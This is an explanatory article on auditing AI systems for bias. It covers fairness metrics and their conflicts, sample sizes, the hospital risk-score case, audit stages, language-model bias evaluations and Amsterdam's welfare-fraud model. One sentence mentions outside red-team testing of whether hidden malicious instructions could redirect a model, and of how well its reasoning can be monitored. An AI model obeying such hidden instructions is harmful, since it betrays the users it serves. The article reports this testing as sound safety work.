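# Independent audits of AI systems for bias, before release and after deployment

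## What is an AI bias audit, and how is bias measured?

An AI bias audit systematically examines whether an automated system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people, judged against stated criteria. Most audited systems sort people, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, rates defendants' risk of reoffending, or matches faces to photographs. The groups are usually defined by characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. High average accuracy can hide a much higher error rate for one group than for another.

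Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe auditing in general as the systematic evaluation of a system, often to check whether it meets predetermined criteria. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that testing by the product team is better called "evaluation" or "assurance" than auditing, because how much the testing contributes to accountability depends on the power and independence of whoever does it.

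An impact assessment is mostly a forecast in which an organisation describes what it plans to do, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. Canada's version for government systems is a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, and in principle an official could complete it without measuring any outcomes. A certification is a verdict that a system meets a published standard. The conformity assessments in the European Union's AI Act are similar, since the provider or an outside body checks a high-risk system against requirements on safety, data, human oversight and more. A bias audit can contribute to either, but it is narrower than both and need not end in a pass or a fail. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited, sets no pass mark.

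Several parties have a stake in an audit's result. For a CV-screening tool, the developer is the company that builds it and the deployer is the employer that uses it on applicants. Either can be the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. A regulator may demand the audit, read it, or penalise an organisation for not having one. The people affected are the applicants, who supply the data and are subject to the decisions.

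Auditors differ in their relationship to the organisation they audit. An internal audit is done by a unit of that organisation, and a contracted audit by an outside firm that the organisation pays. Broadly, a third-party audit is one done by any body other than the developer, the deployer or a contractor that helped build the system, so a paid outsider qualifies if it didn't help build the system. Cen and Alur use the term more strictly, for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The strict usage separates auditors by whether the audited organisation pays them, which matters for any judgement of independence.

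### From paired testers to software

The method predates AI systems. Investigators of housing discrimination sent pairs of testers, matched in income and background but of different race, to ask about the same flat, and compared what the agent offered each of them. Researchers on hiring similarly used matched job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If everything else is equal, the trait that differs is the only plausible explanation for a consistent difference in treatment. Social scientists still run such experiments. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) calculates how large they must be and applies its method to racial discrimination in access to justice.

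Paired tests are easy to run on software, because an auditor can submit thousands of pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) did this with large language models, using between 766 and 2,500 pairs for each concept tested. The 52 biases it detected had an average effect of 3.4 percentage points, too small for a few dozen human testers to detect. Even so, only 35 of the 52 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

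An auditor can also compare results for whole groups instead of pairs. Gender Shades, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did this for commercial face-analysis software. Most bias audits of hiring tools also compare groups, which requires a measure of the difference between their results.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures look only at who gets the favourable outcome:

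- selection rate = people in the group whom the system selects ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the higher of the two rates, which gives 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

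That last number is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, under which US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the text, which allows exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere.

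Technical work on fairness often omits these qualifications and sometimes misstates the rule. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes it as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates. Rates of 10% and 5% would pass that test because they differ by only 0.05, but they would fail the four-fifths rule because their impact ratio is 0.5.

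### Error rates

Selection rates take no account of whether the system was right about anyone. Error rates do. Call a person "positive" if they really have the property that the system is trying to predict, such as going on to reoffend:

- false positive rate = negatives whom the system flags ÷ all negatives
- false negative rate = positives whom the system misses ÷ all positives

The auditor computes each error rate separately for each group and subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Which error harms people depends on how the tool is used. In a criminal case, a false positive can mean detaining a defendant who would not have committed another crime. In hiring, where "positive" means a good worker, the harmful error is a false negative, in which the tool rejects a capable applicant.

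An auditor can compare two groups' error rates by subtracting one from the other or by dividing. Both methods are valid, but they can rank the same algorithms differently. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) reuses published results for five face-recognition algorithms. On white faces, one algorithm missed 4.2% of women and 1.2% of men, while a less accurate one missed 23.3% of women and 13.8% of men. By difference (3 percentage points against nearly 10), the more accurate algorithm is the least biased of the five. By ratio (about 3.5 against 1.7), it is the most biased and the less accurate one is the least biased.

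Calculating error rates also requires knowing the true outcomes, and often nobody does. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that data on real outcomes may not exist. For example, an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. This is probably a large part of why hiring audits rely so heavily on selection rates, despite their faults.

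### Calibration, and why the criteria collide

The best-known dispute over algorithmic bias was about how to measure it. It concerned COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true of the data.

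Northpointe's defence uses a criterion related to *calibration*. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. For example, about 80% of the people who score 80% should turn out positive in each group. A related criterion, predictive parity, considers everyone flagged for scoring above a cut-off. It requires the share of them who turn out positive (the positive predictive value, or PPV) to be the same across groups.

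Calibration does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, "high" for an 80% chance of reoffending and "low" for a 20% chance, and both scores are exactly right in both groups. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 50 | 32 |
| Score "high" | 50, of whom 40 reoffend (80%) | 20, of whom 16 reoffend (80%) |
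| Score "low" | 50, of whom 10 reoffend (20%) | 80, of whom 16 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 32 = 50% |

Among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get the "high" label as those in group B, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive (*x*), and the same average score in both groups for people who turn out negative (*y*). In a calibrated group, the average score must equal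 the base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *y* ÷ (1 − *x*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Chouldechova reached the parallel result for yes-or-no flags through an identity that holds in any group:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

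Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% for every group, a group with a base rate of 50% has a false positive rate of 20%, and a group with a base rate of 20% has a false positive rate of 5%. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to differ between them in at least one of these error rates.

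*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration all conflict with one another. A reasonable objection is that nobody needs exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models nearly met supposedly incompatible criteria at once. Kleinberg and colleagues, however, proved that a score can come very near to meeting their three conditions only if the data come near to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Both findings can be true, because the conflict that remains in practice depends on the size of the base-rate gap and on how much inequality counts as "close". An auditor has to check that case by case.

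An auditor must therefore state the criterion before looking at the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a sensible way to choose one, based on what the output is for. False negatives matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, false positives for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. An audited organisation can equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold, but then two people with the same score can get different decisions.

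Unless the criterion is fixed in advance, almost any imperfect system can pass on some measure. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that yields the most flattering metric. A single metric chosen in good faith can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which hiring data, resampled to equalise base rates, appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but a comparison with data from audit studies showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

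### How many people an audit needs

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. The impact ratio of 0.8 is an estimate from this sample, and a different 200 applicants could have produced a different number. A confidence interval for a ratio is usually calculated from its logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/50 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100), or about 0.158. This gives a 95% interval for the impact ratio of about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are compatible with a tool that advances women at about 59% of the rate of men, and also with one that slightly favours women. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time if the true rates were equal. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level.

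More people would settle it. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use a common approximation for the number required in each group:

*n* = ½ × [(*z*α + *z*β) ÷ (arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂)]²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*α is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, *z*β is 0.84. Rates of 50% and 40% require 387 people per group, and other approximations give results within a few people of 385. With 100 people per group, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size is only about 30%.

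A small employer can learn very little from the impact ratio. If five of ten men and four of ten women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, but one more successful woman would make it 1.0 and one fewer would make it 0.6. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1. The four-fifths rule, applied mechanically, will also raise false alarms. With 100 people in each group and a true selection rate of 45% for everyone, chance alone pushes one group's ratio below 0.8 roughly one time in seven.

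Small groups inside large employers have the same problem, and it gets worse when an auditor combines traits, for instance to look at older women of one ethnicity. Ferrara and colleagues map a "no-power" zone, where a group is too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. If a system turns down half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the gap is significant at the 5% level. If it turns down 90%, as often happens with competitive jobs, the gap can't be significant in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected. More elaborate measures can also lack power. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) found that the power of one test for group differences in predictive performance stayed low even with 2,000 cases when groups or outcomes were unbalanced.

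In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women advance, the p-value is about 0.005, yet the impact ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the gap serious. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the ratio for this reason, because its data included thousands of applicants. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap with its confidence interval, since neither the ratio nor the p-value is much use alone.

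Measuring bias also requires choosing who has to prove what. Cen and Alur liken the starting hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the presumption is that the tool treats men and women alike, the data from the 200 applicants are not enough to overturn it. If the employer must instead show an impact ratio of at least 0.8, the same data are not enough to show that either, because the interval goes down to 0.59. A report of "no significant disparity" from a sample this small therefore does not establish that the tool treats men and women alike.

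### Why a disparity is not yet discrimination

Even if the sample is large enough and the gap is real, the auditor still needs to explain it. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a ranking that correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which is relevant to the job. The auditor then compares people with the same relevant qualifications to see whether a gap remains. Equal selection rates don't rule out bias either, because a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the two effects cancel, while individuals still face different rules.

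US employment law assesses disparities in three steps. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls disproportionately on a protected group. The employer can then respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another procedure that serves the purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. An impact ratio is relevant mainly to the first step, and is not enough to complete it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court found raw workforce percentages insufficient and required salmon cannery workers in Alaska to identify the specific practice responsible.

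The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. It would also presume that selection procedures are job-related. Former EEOC leaders dispute this. In a response summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with effect from January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform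 Guidelines* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability itself would remain, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

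## What can an audit before release find?

Before release there are no real decisions to count, so an auditor must work from the design, past records and artificial test cases. These can still reveal a lot, because most of the choices that produce bias come during development, when the developer decides what to predict, which data to use, what counts as a correct answer, how to train the model, where to put the cut-off score and what the person acting on the result will see.

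Corrections also usually take less work before release. A developer who finds a bad target then can change it and retrain the model. After release, customers may have built procedures around the scores, and some people have already lost out. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, warn that an audit after deployment can delay remedies while the harm spreads. Raji and colleagues, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), repeat an engineers' warning that machine-learning models mix their data sources so thoroughly that nobody can improve one part in isolation, so a late fix means testing everything again. Neither paper estimates how much work an early correction saves, and some changes, such as moving a cut-off score, are easy at any time.

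### Choosing what to predict

The best-known case of bias at the first stage is a commercial risk score that helps American hospitals choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a hospital that automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

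The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, which outsiders rarely get. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

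The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Sicker patients do cost more, but black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are. The researchers suggest that barriers to care, mistrust and discrimination by doctors all contribute to the difference in costs.

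To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present the second figure as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it comes from the simulated swap. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, the gain was smaller:

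| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients among those it identified. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so whether it is an improvement depends on the programme's purpose.

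The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost. On stored data, this cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study appeared, the manufacturer had not yet released an improved version, and the researchers reported no results from hospitals using one.

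A test of the scores against patients' health during development would have caught the problem. The tester sorts patients into bands by score, counts each patient's chronic conditions in the following year, and compares black and white patients within each band. The manufacturer evidently had the data for this, since it ran the analysis once somebody asked. Checking calibration by race against cost would have missed the problem, because black and white patients with similar scores went on to cost similar amounts. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor should therefore test a model against some measure of its purpose other than the one it learned to predict, because an accurate model with a bad target can otherwise look fair.

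### From the data to the screen

An audit before release can find that the data under-represents a group. Raji and colleagues give the example of a smile detector built on CelebA, a public collection of face photographs. The sexes look reasonably balanced at 58% and 42%, but 78% of the people are 45 or younger, and one of the two skin-tone groups makes up 86% of the total. An auditor can find the imbalance by counting, and can check whether it matters by measuring errors for each group. The test also needs enough people from each group. A sample of 1,000 photographs from the same collection would include about 142 from the smaller skin-tone group, but detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 40% takes 387 per group. The auditor would need about 2,700 photographs, or a separate collection from the smaller group. The developer could then use similar photographs to improve the training data.

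A model learns from labels, the recorded answers in its training data, and these can reflect other people's bias. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring models learn from supervisors' ratings and policing models from recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look. A model that reproduces prejudiced ratings will score as accurate, so the auditor needs a second measure to compare with the labels. In their own health study, Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and blood-pressure readings. An employer might compare ratings with sales or error counts. Without a second measure, the auditor can only report that the bias in the labels is unknown.

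Training can add bias even when the labels are sound, because a model may fit the largest group best or infer race from other details. Removing race from the inputs is a weak safeguard, as the health algorithm shows. Auditors can instead run paired tests and compare error rates and calibration between groups on data the model has not seen. Developers can also train several versions and compare them. The three models in the table used the same data and training method, and all predicted the various outcomes reasonably well. Before release is a good time to look for a less discriminatory alternative, since trying one takes little more than another training run.

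The cut-off score can turn a modest difference into a large one. Suppose that two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average half a standard deviation lower:

| Share of higher-scoring group selected | Share of lower-scoring group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

The same model can pass the four-fifths rule when an employer accepts most applicants and fail it badly when an employer accepts only a few. An audit before release should therefore report results for a range of cut-offs, especially if the deployer will choose its own.

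Finally, an audit can test the interface. Developers sometimes rely on a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes, and the health study provides rare evidence on whether this works. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Random choice within each score band would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between the actual and random figures, so the doctors may not have corrected any of the model's mistakes. Before release, an auditor can ask staff to work through old cases using the new screen, then compare their decisions by group.

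### An internal audit, stage by stage

Someone inside the company has to run these tests while the design can still change. Raji and colleagues propose a five-stage internal audit for this, drawing on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one who wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and another who wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

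The first stage is *scoping*. The auditors read the product requirements, ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely examine the system at this stage. In *mapping*, they record who built what, interview those people and review the files on earlier versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method that lists and ranks foreseeable failures. A false positive from the child-abuse tool could break up a family, and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead. The smile detector's failures are milder but mostly affect particular groups, such as autistic people and people from cultures where smiling is more formal.

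In *artifact collection*, the auditors gather the documents on a checklist, including a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, and a model card, which gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it.

Most of the *testing* comes after this. The auditors feed the system inputs designed to trigger the failures they ranked earlier, including inputs that combine several traits, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, in *reflection*, they compare the results with the aims set during scoping and agree a mitigation plan with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead with more varied training data and the smile trigger off by default. The consultancy might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool, which is much easier before anyone depends on it.

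All the records go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from US medical-device regulation. An outside auditor can use the file to reconstruct decisions that can't be seen in the finished model. For the health algorithm, such a file could have shown who chose cost as the target, which alternatives they considered and whether anyone compared the scores with illness. The auditor can also rerun the tests, check whether the engineers carried out the mitigation plan, and compare the system's intended uses with how customers use it. Many companies keep no such file. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, which leaves auditors unable to check datasets properly.

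The file's reliability also depends on the candour of the people who wrote it, and Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. Even a sincere team might have missed the health algorithm's flaw, because scoping compares a product with its competitors and the industry normally predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The procedure's designers also don't specify how close to parity a system must be to pass. Their examples explain the method, but both clients are imaginary, so the examples can't show how well it works in a real company.

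### Bias tests for language models

A general-purpose language model is harder to audit before release because it has no single target or cut-off, and its developer cannot foresee every use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore rejects fixed requirements such as the four-fifths rule. It recommends that developers disclose information about context and suppliers, and that evaluators test systems under different designs and inputs.

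Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives results for the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). One BBQ question introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks which was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown", and the model answered 100% of such questions correctly. On questions that included the information needed to answer, its accuracy was 89.9%. Its bias score on those questions was −0.91%, meaning it was slightly more likely to avoid a correct answer when that answer matched a stereotype.

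These results are good, but the first is not very informative. Claude Opus 5 also scored 100% on the ambiguous questions and Mythos 5 scored 99.9%, so this half of the test barely distinguishes between recent models. Answering multiple-choice questions about strangers is also a very different task from ranking CVs.

Anthropic also tests for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints, using an automated method it described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). A Claude model grades whether the two answers to each pair show comparable depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 list a "first-person fairness" evaluation, which concerns fairness towards the person using the chatbot.

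Outside testers have mostly examined risks other than bias. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.6's knowledge of biology. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute studied how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, and the security company Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in other content could redirect it. METR, a research group, assessed the ability of Anthropic's model to speed up AI research. None of these tests measured bias between groups. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations in-house, apparently including the BBQ and political tests.

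A model's good score is also weak evidence of how a product built on it will behave. Anthropic ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of appropriate responses was 60% without a system prompt and 94% with the one in Anthropic's own app. A company that turns the model into a CV screener will write different instructions, add its own data and choose its own cut-off. The product may not exist yet when the model is tested. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

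### Agents and simulated users

Some researchers have tried to make tests closer to real use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that writes questions that differ only in a trait such as the user's sex, then focuses on topics where it finds bias, such as parental care. It can also replace the stated trait with a hint, such as a first name.

Agents need different tests because they make choices on a person's behalf. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired everyday activities from a US government survey with race, gender identity or political ideology, making 804 pairs. For each pair, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options. The researchers then had the model play 20 invented people from each group and compared their choices. They found significant differences in 506 cases, covering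 every area of daily life in the survey. In 20 cases where the choice was between formal and informal channels, the Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, black and Asian characters.

The 506 cases don't measure how often agents are biased, because the researchers were searching for bias and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. With four attempts at the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a "finding" in at most about 19% of pairings, or roughly 150, so most of the 506 are probably real differences in the model's behaviour. Their practical meaning is less clear, because the study shows how the model portrays a Native American person's behaviour, not how a hiring tool would treat a Native American applicant.

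Asking the public to judge the cases helped only partly, because people who share a stereotype can overlook it. Alexander and colleagues had 500 people choose which cases most deserved review. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, but another found it realistic.

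### Unknown uses and launch dates

A live pilot, such as the one Amsterdam ran for its welfare model, can test a system on real people instead of invented ones, but it covers only the uses somebody thought to include. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make even a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

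Launch schedules limit what outsiders can do. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute says that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, and that it could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. OpenAI also corrected some of its health results 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation, so a deployer who relied on the launch-day figures would have had incorrect results. There is no evidence that haste caused the error.

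### Can an audit approve an unjust objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit may certify an unfair policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. A punitive welfare system could be accurate, have equal error rates and still be unjust. They call this risk "bias laundering", without suggesting that auditors mean to hide anything. They want every consequential audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision.

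This objection is strong against audits that only calculate ratios, but weaker against the procedure of Raji and colleagues, who examine a system's purpose before testing it and warn against treating metrics as ends in themselves. Measurement can also expose a bad objective. The health researchers used counts of chronic illnesses to show that cost was the wrong target.

But their count was persuasive because hardly anyone disputes that a care programme should help ill people. Comparing groups cannot settle a disagreement about whether a city should score welfare claimants at all. An auditor can ask that question and record who answered it, but somebody else needs the authority to stop the project. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence the objective before deployment. An internal auditor whose employer has already promised the product to a customer is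 poorly placed to influence it on their behalf.

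## What does an audit after deployment add?

An audit after deployment can measure how a system treats the people who really apply, which auditors have to guess before release. Diakopoulos describes the later audit as an evaluation of a system's past behaviour, while the earlier one imitates expected use. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can only really determine discrimination once it has happened. That is a little too strong, since the developer of the hospital risk score could have found its bias in stored records, but some bias doesn't exist until people start using the system.

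### How a system becomes biased in use

A system can pass an audit and become biased later even if the model doesn't change. The simplest cause is a change in who applies. Suppose a CV screener advances 50% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 30% of those with a gap. In the test data, 10% of the men and 15% of the women have a gap, so the tool advances 48% of men and 47% of women, an impact ratio of 0.98. The employer then starts a scheme for people returning to work after raising children, and 60% of the women who apply have a gap. With the same rule, the tool now advances 38% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

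A new cut-off can have a similar effect. An employer that gets far more applications than it expected may raise the cut-off until only 16% of the higher-scoring group gets through, instead of 50%. With the bell curves in the earlier example, the impact ratio drops from 0.62 to 0.42.

Staff can add bias by overruling the tool for some people and not for others. Suppose the tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and managers then also advance 15 of the rejected men but only 3 of the rejected women. In total, 55 men and 43 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.78 times the men's. An audit of the recommendations alone would show equal rates. To detect the difference and trace it to staff, the auditor needs both the recommendation and the final decision for each person.

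Feedback into the training data works more slowly. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have made an error on a form, and a fraud model flags 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. If the flags are no better than chance, investigators find 30 errors in group A and 10 in group B. If the developer then retrains the model on these results and counts everyone who wasn't investigated as error-free, the model learns that group A is three times as risky. Training only on the investigated cases would avoid this particular mistake, because the error rate among them is 10% in both groups.

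Suppliers also replace their models. A new version may give everyone lower scores, and an employer that doesn't know this may keep its cut-off at 70, which far fewer people will then reach. A new version may also treat the groups differently, which an auditor can check by running the same paired tests on both versions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the model and its results. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is their joint story, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) explains the analysis.

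Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare-benefit fraud. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

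In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
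| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical after deployment, because an auditor can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. However, the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants.

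The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, its public description of Smart Check, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

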